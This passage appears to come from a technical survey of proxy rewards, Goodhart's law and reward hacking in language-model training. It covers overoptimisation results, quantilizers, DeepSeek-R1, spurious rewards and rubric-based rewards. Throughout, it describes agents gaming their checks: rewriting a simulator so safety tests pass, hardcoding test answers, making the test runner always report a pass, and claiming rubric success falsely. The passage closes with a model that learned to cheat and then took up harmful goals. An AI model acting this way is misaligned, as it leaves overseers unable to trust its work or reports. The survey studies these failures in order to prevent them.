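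A proxy is hackable if it ranks two policies in the wrong order, even if both are above the baseline and neither is harmful. The definition distinguishes a missed opportunity from a disaster, but it doesn't predict which of them a particular proxy will produce.

### Assumptions that lead to disaster

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that proxies lead to disaster. In one of its examples, an agent maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings exceed a limit. A capable agent could raise the limits to reduce outages and rewrite the simulator so that the tests still pass, which would risk a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted. The designers could correct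 this reward once they noticed the problem, but there may be far too many such problems to rule out in advance.

Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The reward depends only on outcomes, and the designers fix it before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent understands its environment completely and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about another.
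- Which outcomes the agent can bring about is unrelated to how good they are.

The theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information about the designers' preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ q)

Here p is the highest chance any single outcome has of being attainable, and V† is the lowest true value that counts as safe. q is the expected true value from optimising the best reward that contains no information about people's preferences, plus half the standard deviation of that value. The KL divergence is between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and q. The minimum is large if particular outcomes are rarely attainable or if optimising an unrelated reward yields almost no true value.

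For example, if V† is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the divergence is about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so at least 2.3 million comparisons would be needed, which is expensive but possible. If p were one in a billion, the minimum would be 2.3 billion.

Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first ones were unattainable. But identifying a safe outcome takes terabytes only if safe outcomes are so rare that finding one by chance would be as unlikely as correctly guessing trillions of coin tosses in a row. They don't measure how rare safe outcomes are.

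The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumption that outcomes have independent values. Real preferences have patterns, so a reward model can often estimate the value of a new answer from similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, where all outcomes in a group have the same value and different groups have independent values. They argue that grouping may not help much, because each group might be as hard to attain as a single outcome.

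That argument assumes that all the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together, which seems doubtful. In their model, an outcome includes every request users will make of the software, so any one outcome is very unlikely to be attainable. A broad group such as "the grid keeps running safely" would cover many different sequences of requests, and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of its outcomes, so the value of p for that group would be close to 1 and the minimum would be much smaller. Marklund and colleagues could reply that no group so easy to describe contains only good outcomes, since a reward for keeping the grid running might also favour an agent that nobody can switch off. The theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, which is about whether good outcomes form broad groups that designers can describe or teach by example.

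Current systems also don't fit the assumption about the agent. Designers usually stop reinforcement learning before the policy reaches the proxy's optimum, then deploy the policy without further training. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a policy isn't explicitly maximising its reward when people use it, though it might behave as if it were. They don't settle when these systems are safe or whether updating the reward during use would prevent disaster.

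## How much optimisation a proxy can bear

Nearly every proxy is hackable, but moderate training on a flawed one may still improve the policy, so designers could accept the flaws and deliberately stop short of the proxy's optimum. They would have to avoid training past the point where the true objective starts to fall, which is called overoptimisation. How easily they can do that depends on how the proxy fails.

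### Four ways a proxy fails under pressure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect the coding agent.

Regressional failure comes from noise in the score. A wrong patch can pass every test because the tests miss the inputs it gets wrong. If the agent writes a hundred patches and the trainers keep the one that passes the most tests, they will tend to pick one that scored well partly because the tests missed its mistakes.

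In extremal failure, the proxy correlates with the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Among the base policy's patches, those that pass more tests are mostly better. But after heavy training, the agent might write patches full of special cases, unlike any the base policy produced, and these could pass every test without solving the general problem.

Causal failure happens when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains. Good code often comes with many tests, because careful programmers write both. If designers reward a coding agent for adding tests, it will add them, but its code may not get any better.

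In adversarial failure, the agent games the measure. It might work out what the hidden tests check and write the expected answers into its code, or alter the program that runs the tests so that it always reports a pass.

Limiting optimisation affects these mechanisms differently. Simple regressional and causal failures mostly waste effort, so optimising harder achieves less than the score suggests but need not do harm. Extremal failure has a turning point, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the behaviour changes sharply. Adversarial failure depends on the agent's capabilities as well as its training time, so a training budget that was safe for one agent may be unsafe for a more capable one.

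### Selecting on a noisy score

The simplest case is a proxy U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error. Suppose both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0. The expected true value of an option that scores u is then

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If a proxy score u is the sum of the true value and an independent error, both standard normal, the expected true value is u/2. The best-scoring of 100 options has an average score of about 3.5 and an average true value of about 1.8. For the best of 10,000, the figures are about 5.4 and 2.7. The gap between score and true value grows, but the true value keeps rising, so the only reason to stop is the resources needed to draw more options.

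Designers who know the size of the error can correct for it. Halving every score gives estimates that are right on average but leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a patch that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected true value of 1.5. A patch that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 is the better choice, because its expected true value is 1.6.

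### When a few errors are enormous

The result is very different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value returns to its level before selection as selection on the proxy gets stronger. This happens because an extreme score is then nearly always due to an extreme error.

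For example, let V be standard normal again, but let the error exceed x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. The table compares this with the case where the error is also standard normal.

| Options kept, by score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
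| Top one in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a designer who keeps the top 10% does much better than one who keeps the top 0.1%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) contains a similar result. When errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

A penalty on KL divergence may not prevent this. Suppose the probability that the base policy's answers score above t is about 1/t³. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average score, with a KL divergence from the base policy of only about 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of a score above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed proxy, there are policies with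 arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence. They don't prove that training will find such a policy.

They also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for a chat model's answers were roughly normal, though the larger reward model's rewards for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They then searched for strings that the larger model scored unusually highly. Producing the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while adding more than 13 nats of KL divergence. This suggests light-tailed errors, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

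Light tails guarantee rising true value only if the error is also independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think it usually isn't. In one of their examples, the true value is standard normal and the score is exact for answers with a true value above 1 or below −1. Answers in between have errors with a standard deviation of 2. Almost all the highest scores therefore go to these answers, so hard selection can't raise the average true value much above 1.

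Designers can rule out heavy-tailed error by capping the reward, as the coding agent's pass/fail scoring does. But a cap can distort the objective. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to limit the size of its biggest losses. A cap also doesn't help if bad answers can earn the maximum reward.

### The rise and fall of the true score

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation in language models. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90% of these to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

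The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fitted the gain in the gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly it then declines. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 after 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. It would still be 1.16 at 60,000 samples and would reach zero only at about 200 billion. With those coefficients, sampling would become too expensive long before the proxy did much harm.

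Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, in that the gold score at any given divergence was no higher with the penalty than without it. The researchers caution that this last result may depend on their training settings.

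Independent normal error can't explain the decline, because the gold score would then rise whenever the proxy score did. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, in which the policy's answers move away from those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues suggest that answers with large errors tend to have features that people dislike, which would make the error depend on the true value. Both explanations could be right.

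Refitting the proxy on fresh answers should help with extremal failure. If designers do this k times at equal intervals, the reinforcement learning formula implies an extra gain of βd log k, provided that α and β stay the same and the distances between refits sum to d. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. They note that their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can. The gold model is itself a proxy for people, so the experiment leaves out any gap between people's labels and what they want.

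Later experiments extended the result to other methods and models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimisation.

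Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy made possible. This score grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), which fitted the data far better than M or √M. For the smallest proxy, however, log M fitted about as well.

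They also prove a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving more than about log(pM) nats from the base policy can't raise this limit. Even in the most favourable case, p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations and a million allow 5.4. More data therefore allows more optimisation against a proxy, but the limit rises slowly. Aouad and colleagues tested the law by selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed policy. They have not tested it with human judgements or by training a policy.

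### Stopping by the angle between two rewards

Designers need the gold score to find the peak of these curves. Without it, they need another way to decide when to stop optimising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from geometry.

A policy's value is a weighted sum of its visit counts, so one can picture the visit counts as a point inside a many-sided solid and each reward as a direction. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it meets a face of the solid, then along the face. The true reward points in another direction, at an angle of at most θ from the proxy. If the point is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. The true reward is certain to rise only if that sum is less than 90 degrees. Training should therefore stop when

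(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the proxy's rate of increase when the point moves straight in its direction. If θ is 30 degrees, this means stopping when the proxy rises at less than half its full rate. A perfect proxy has an angle of zero, so training can continue to the optimum.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented this every time, but the policies lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is so large because the rule stops optimisation as soon as *any* true reward within the angle might fall, even though most would have kept rising.

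The rule meets the improvement standard, since the true reward never falls below its starting value. If θ is less than 90 degrees and the starting policy is not already on a face of the solid, the first stretch of training must raise the true reward. But if designers assume too small an angle, the policy may do as badly as one trained with no limit. They could estimate the angle by having experts score a sample of behaviour, but for a coding agent they would also have to approximate how often it visits each of an enormous number of possible states.

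### Penalising departures from the base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how well the proxy and the true reward correlate in the base policy's behaviour, which is easier to observe. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which the proxy is average speed and the true objective is short journeys. Under ordinary driving, the two are correlated. A policy trained on speed alone made the cars it controlled block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

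Suppose the correlation is r, and put both rewards on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Then for any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visit frequencies. It is the ratio of the trained policy's frequency to the base policy's, averaged over what the trained policy does, minus 1. If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.375. With the same r and χ² but a proxy gain of 0.5, the lower bound is −0.125, so the policy might have got worse.

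Designers can train on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². This penalises making rare behaviour more common much more heavily than a KL penalty does. Raising the probability of an answer from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats but a χ² of about 100.

Laidlaw and colleagues penalise changes in the situations a policy reaches as well as changes in its actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changed the distribution of actions, but eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The table shows the median true reward in four environments. For the chatbot, each episode is a single response, so the two kinds of penalty differ only in their formula.

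| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

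The χ² penalty on visits achieved about 85% of the improvement available from the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in pandemic control. These figures are for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and designers could not have identified that strength without measuring the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. On the same scale, this gives

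true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For the policy with a proxy gain of 0.9, the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.375 to 0.46. But both bounds are positive exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²), so the new one doesn't certify any policy that the old one couldn't. In the paper's experiments, this method gave better worst-case results than the original penalty, with competitive true rewards. The original method's policies also sometimes did things the base policy never did, because the network that estimated the divergence had not trained enough. Neither bound applies in those cases.

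When the bound is positive, the policy meets the improvement standard. If training finds no such policy, the designers can keep the base policy. The designers still have to choose a value for r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do so. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. But for any policy with a positive proxy gain, assuming a higher r raises the worst-case return, so a good worst-case return is not evidence that the assumed r is right.

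### Choosing at random from the top fraction

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit optimisation without knowing how the proxy relates to the true objective. Her quantilizer ranks the base policy's options by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. For the coding agent, q = 0.01 could mean drawing 1,000 patches from the base policy, keeping the 10 highest-scoring ones and submitting one of them at random.

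Sampling from the top fraction q of a base policy's options, as ranked by the proxy, makes each option at most 1/q times as probable as it was under the base policy. If harm is never negative, expected harm can rise by a factor of at most 1/q, even if the proxy ranks the most harmful options highest. For example, if expected harm is 0.001 under the base policy and q = 0.01, it can rise to at most 0.1. Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap, since it makes each answer at most n times as probable.

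The cap applies to a single choice, so if an agent makes three choices in a row with q = 0.01 each time, a harmful sequence could become up to a million times as probable. To keep the factor at 100, the agent has to rank whole plans, and the base policy must already produce good plans reasonably often.

A quantilizer also sacrifices some true value when the proxy is good. With normal error, a random choice from the top 1% of options by proxy score has an average true value of 1.9, compared with 2.7 for the highest-scoring of 10,000 options. With the heavy-tailed error, a random choice from the top 1% averages 0.7, and a larger q would do better.

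The guarantee doesn't meet the improvement standard, because it allows harm to increase a hundredfold and doesn't imply any benefit. It helps with the worth-the-cost standard by capping one of the downsides. Designers can compare that cap with the expected benefit and with the cost of a better proxy.

### Learning the limit from the base policy

None of these methods meets the same-ranking or same-optimum standard for an imperfect proxy, and each depends on a quantity that designers must estimate. The correlation and the harm rate seem the easiest to estimate, because people can examine the base policy's output before training. For example, if maintainers rated 100 of the coding agent's patches and the ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with the test scores, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63.

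Rare disasters are a bigger problem. Suppose the true reward normally has a standard deviation of 1, but one patch in a million destroys a customer's data and is worth −1,000,000. Such patches raise the standard deviation to about 1,000 and make the true reward's correlation with the test score tiny, unless the tests detect the problem. A sample of 10,000 patches has only a 1% chance of including one, so the designers would probably overestimate the correlation and use a penalty that was much too weak. Fluri and colleagues show that, for the same reason, a learned reward with a very low average error can still lead to high regret, because its large errors can fall on cases that are rare in the data.

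A quantilizer requires a very low harm rate before selection. About 3,000 harmless patches in a row would justify 95% confidence that no more than one patch in a thousand does harm, but selecting with q = 0.01 could raise that limit to one in ten. To keep the limit at one in a thousand after selection, the designers would need about 300,000 harmless patches in a row, each checked well enough to notice any harm.

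If the base policy tampers with its tests in 1% of attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 offers no protection, because every patch in the top 1% could involve tampering. A designer would have to remove that behaviour from the base policy or make the tests tamper-proof before relying on limited optimisation.

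## Simple rewards in the training of language models

Designers can look for a reward that stays reliable through long training instead of limiting how hard they optimise a weak proxy. For language models, they mostly choose among fixed checks, learned reward models and rubrics.

A fixed check applies a rule, such as comparing the final answer with a known one or running tests, and the result is called a verifiable reward. A reward model uses earlier judgements to predict how good an answer is. A rubric lists criteria for a particular prompt, and a language model judges which of them an answer meets.

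| Reward | What designers supply | What it can cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed check | A known answer or a set of tests | Results that a program can verify | Ignores everything except the result |
| Rubric | Weighted criteria for each prompt | Any quality that someone can put into words | Misses faults that nobody listed, and the judge makes mistakes |
| Reward model | Many comparisons or ratings | Anything that influenced the judgements | Unreliable on unfamiliar answers, and nobody can read its rule |

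A fixed check usually has the shortest description and the narrowest coverage. A rubric's criteria are readable, but they are only part of the reward, which also includes the judge, a neural network that has to interpret them.

### What DeepSeek rewarded

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the best-known case for fixed checks, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason. The company started with a base model that had only been pretrained and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The reward was the sum of the scores from two rules, weighted equally. One rule checked the final answer against the known answer, or ran the model's code on test cases. The other checked that the model had put its reasoning between designated tags, and neither judged the reasoning itself.

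The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. After 10,400 steps, the share of problems it solved on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised this to 86.7%. The model had also learned to write much longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded these habits directly.

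DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using neural reward models on these problems. It had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the models would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. A rule that compares two numbers is harder to exploit. It gives the right result even if the solution is unlike anything the base policy would have written, whereas a reward model has to extrapolate.

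Training with the simple reward produced a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that wrote text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the company trained on example conversations and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. That reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text. The company also added reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

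The final stage raised the AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%, but the score on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to general requests, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect the judges' preferences, because a language model judges AlpacaEval and the helpfulness reward model was trained on another language model's judgements. DeepSeek acknowledges that it has no equally dependable reward for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on those tasks remains an open problem.

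The gains also come partly from the base model. DeepSeek says its pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages containing answers generated by OpenAI's models. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that if the right answer is already among the base model's 15 most probable guesses, training can make it the most probable one. On that view, the reward selects from abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

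### Gains from random rewards

If the base model supplies most of the ability, even a bad reward might bring it out. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by training copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with different rewards. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, on which the model scored 49.4% before this training.

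| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced a 21.4-point gain, and rewarding correct answers added only 7.7 points more. Someone who saw only the 21.4-point gain might have concluded that the coin toss was a good reward.

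The effect was much weaker in other models and on newer questions. Llama and OLMo models mostly improved little or got worse when trained on random or wrong rewards. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than any of the models, rewarding correct answers clearly worked best. The other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues attributed part of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model works through a problem by writing Python code that it can't run. Before training, 65% of Qwen's answers used code reasoning, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training on any of the spurious rewards raised the share of answers using code reasoning to about 90% or more. But if each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, even using code every time would have raised the score only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5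 points. The switch to code therefore explains little more than half of the gain from random rewards, unless it also made the answers more accurate.

Shao and colleagues also explain how rewards assigned by coin toss could reinforce a model's habits. Suppose half the attempts at a problem get a reward of 1. GRPO, the training method that they and DeepSeek used, gives those attempts a credit of +1 and the others −1. Random credits should cancel out over many attempts, but GRPO also limits how far each update can go. If the limit is 20%, it ignores upward pushes on a token whose probability has already risen by that much, but still applies downward ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because probabilities stop at 1. GRPO likewise ignores downward pushes on tokens that have fallen by 20%, whether they are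 rare or common. The overall effect is to favour whatever the model already does most.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed checks, describes two competing explanations. One is that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that spurious rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

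The other explanation is that strong models improve under random rewards whether or not they have seen the test. Its supporters report gains on models outside the Qwen family and argue that the bias from GRPO's limit is too small to teach anything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that the limit mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo model on strings of random tokens with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour the model already has, and some of the random updates then reinforce it.

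Researchers also dispute how large the gains were. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model whose reasoning has supposedly improved should at least beat what the untrained model achieves with a few worked examples in its prompt. If researchers measure the starting score with an unsuitable prompt, some of the apparent improvement may just be the model learning the expected format.

These explanations are compatible, and *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, limits and models. The same doubt applies to DeepSeek's result because the 2024 AIME is also older than DeepSeek's base model, although DeepSeek reports tests on fresh problems too. DeepSeek's model gained 62 points on the 2024 AIME, far more than the roughly 10 points Qwen gained with random rewards. But the two models differ too much for this comparison to show how much the accuracy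 reward contributed.

### Rubrics as a reward

Many requests have no single correct answer. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to these, and in 2025 researchers used them for medicine, science and following complex instructions. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 if not.

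When a rubric's scores are added up, an answer can make up for failing an important criterion by meeting easy ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives a weight of 4 to telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 to each of three pieces of background information. An answer with all the background but no mention of an ambulance scores 0.6, while one that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 0.4. Designers can group criteria so that a group counts only if the answer meets all of them, but this brings back the learning problems of all-or-nothing rewards.

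*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) examined how much the result depends on the judge. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the rubrics and other settings the same. A panel of three stronger models then graded the answers. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

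Training with the strong judge worked fairly well by the rubric's standard. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the score had reached 0.316 and was still rising when training ended. With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak judge's own scores kept rising, so designers who watched only those would have had no reason to stop training.

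To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share of these credits that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made similar mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, when they had to assume something it never stated, or when it matched the general topic but not the specific claim.

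Other researchers have also found models claiming success. In 2025 Yun He and colleagues saw models mislead the judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a model that increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when it left out the required explanation. After 600 training steps, all eight of the model's answers to the same prompt got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric could no longer be used to rank them.

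### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and asked the panel to compare its answers with the base model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had changed the average ratings as follows:

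| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern, since about 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. It's easy to list what a good answer should mention but hard to list every way an answer could be wrong, misleading or padded. The trained model's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

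The evidence linking the rubrics' emphasis to the decline in quality is correlational, and the team had the budget for only one training run per setting. The comparison without a rubric also relies on a panel of language models. The panel agrees with human experts on individual criteria about as well as human graders agree with one another, but that doesn't validate its overall preferences.

Researchers have tried several fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies between steps. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training. *OPD Before RL* has the judge quote the text that supports any credit it gives.

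Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell when to stop training that doesn't require an outside panel. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its context, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. A small drop suggests that the policy has learned what the rubric requires. In all four of their main runs, the drop was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's rubric scores peaked. However, the panel applied the same rubric, so this method can detect a judge's errors but not the rubric's omissions.

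### Does compression create the blind spots?

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for failures of all three kinds of reward. According to its Proxy Compression Hypothesis, an output's true value depends on many features z, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. The evaluator reduces these features to a score, C(z), which is the same for some outputs that people would rate very differently. For example, a fixed check that looks only at the final answer gives a score of 1 to both a valid proof and an invented argument that happens to reach the same answer.

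According to the hypothesis, this compression combines with two other processes. First, optimisation pushes the policy towards bad outputs that score well, because these are often easier to produce than good ones. Second, designers repair the evaluator and the policy adapts to the repair, until the evaluator and the policy may end up with the same blind spots. The survey predicts that more capable models will move from superficial tricks, such as writing at length, to manipulating the judge and eventually the tests or tools around it.

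Compressing a goal into a single reward isn't enough to cause failure, though, since a reward for winning at chess leaves out nothing a player wants. Wahi (2026) likewise notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a single number can perfectly preserve the ranking a task needs. The hypothesis that compression causes failure is more useful as a list of things to check than as a prediction, since it doesn't specify which omissions will matter or how much optimisation will expose them.

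Wahi compares the effects of optimising a flawed score by training the model's weights, selecting the highest-scoring of many outputs, or rewriting the prompt. The paper reports no new experiments on language models, so it doesn't test the hypothesis. It illustrates it with calculations for an imaginary policy that has five possible outputs and an initial average true reward of 0.31. Proxy A overrates two poor outputs that are rare at first. Proxy B gives 0.9 to a worthless output that the policy already produces half the time. The table shows the average true reward.

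| Method | Proxy A, highest point | Proxy A, strongest optimisation | Proxy B, strongest optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best of up to 4,096 outputs | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt changes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, choosing the best of 8 outputs gives a true reward of 0.68, but choosing the best of 100 gives only 0.29, which is worse than not optimising. Changing the prompt does much less harm, because the calculation limits how far a prompt can shift the policy. This limit doesn't prevent harm with proxy B, because the bad output is already common and a modest shift can make it dominate. The calculation represents weight training and prompt changes with simplified formulas, so the figures don't show which method is safest in practice.

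Wahi also shows that moving further from the base policy isn't necessarily more dangerous. In an example with three equally likely outputs, the proxy overrates one. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.28 from the base can make that output less common, while one with a divergence of only 0.013 makes it more common.

Wahi's evidence from real systems comes from earlier work. In one case, automatically rewriting a prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. The model's weights hadn't changed, so designers can't prevent reward hacking just by avoiding training.

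### When coding rewards have loopholes

A loophole can also affect a model's behavior on other tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints on how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imaginary bad actors.

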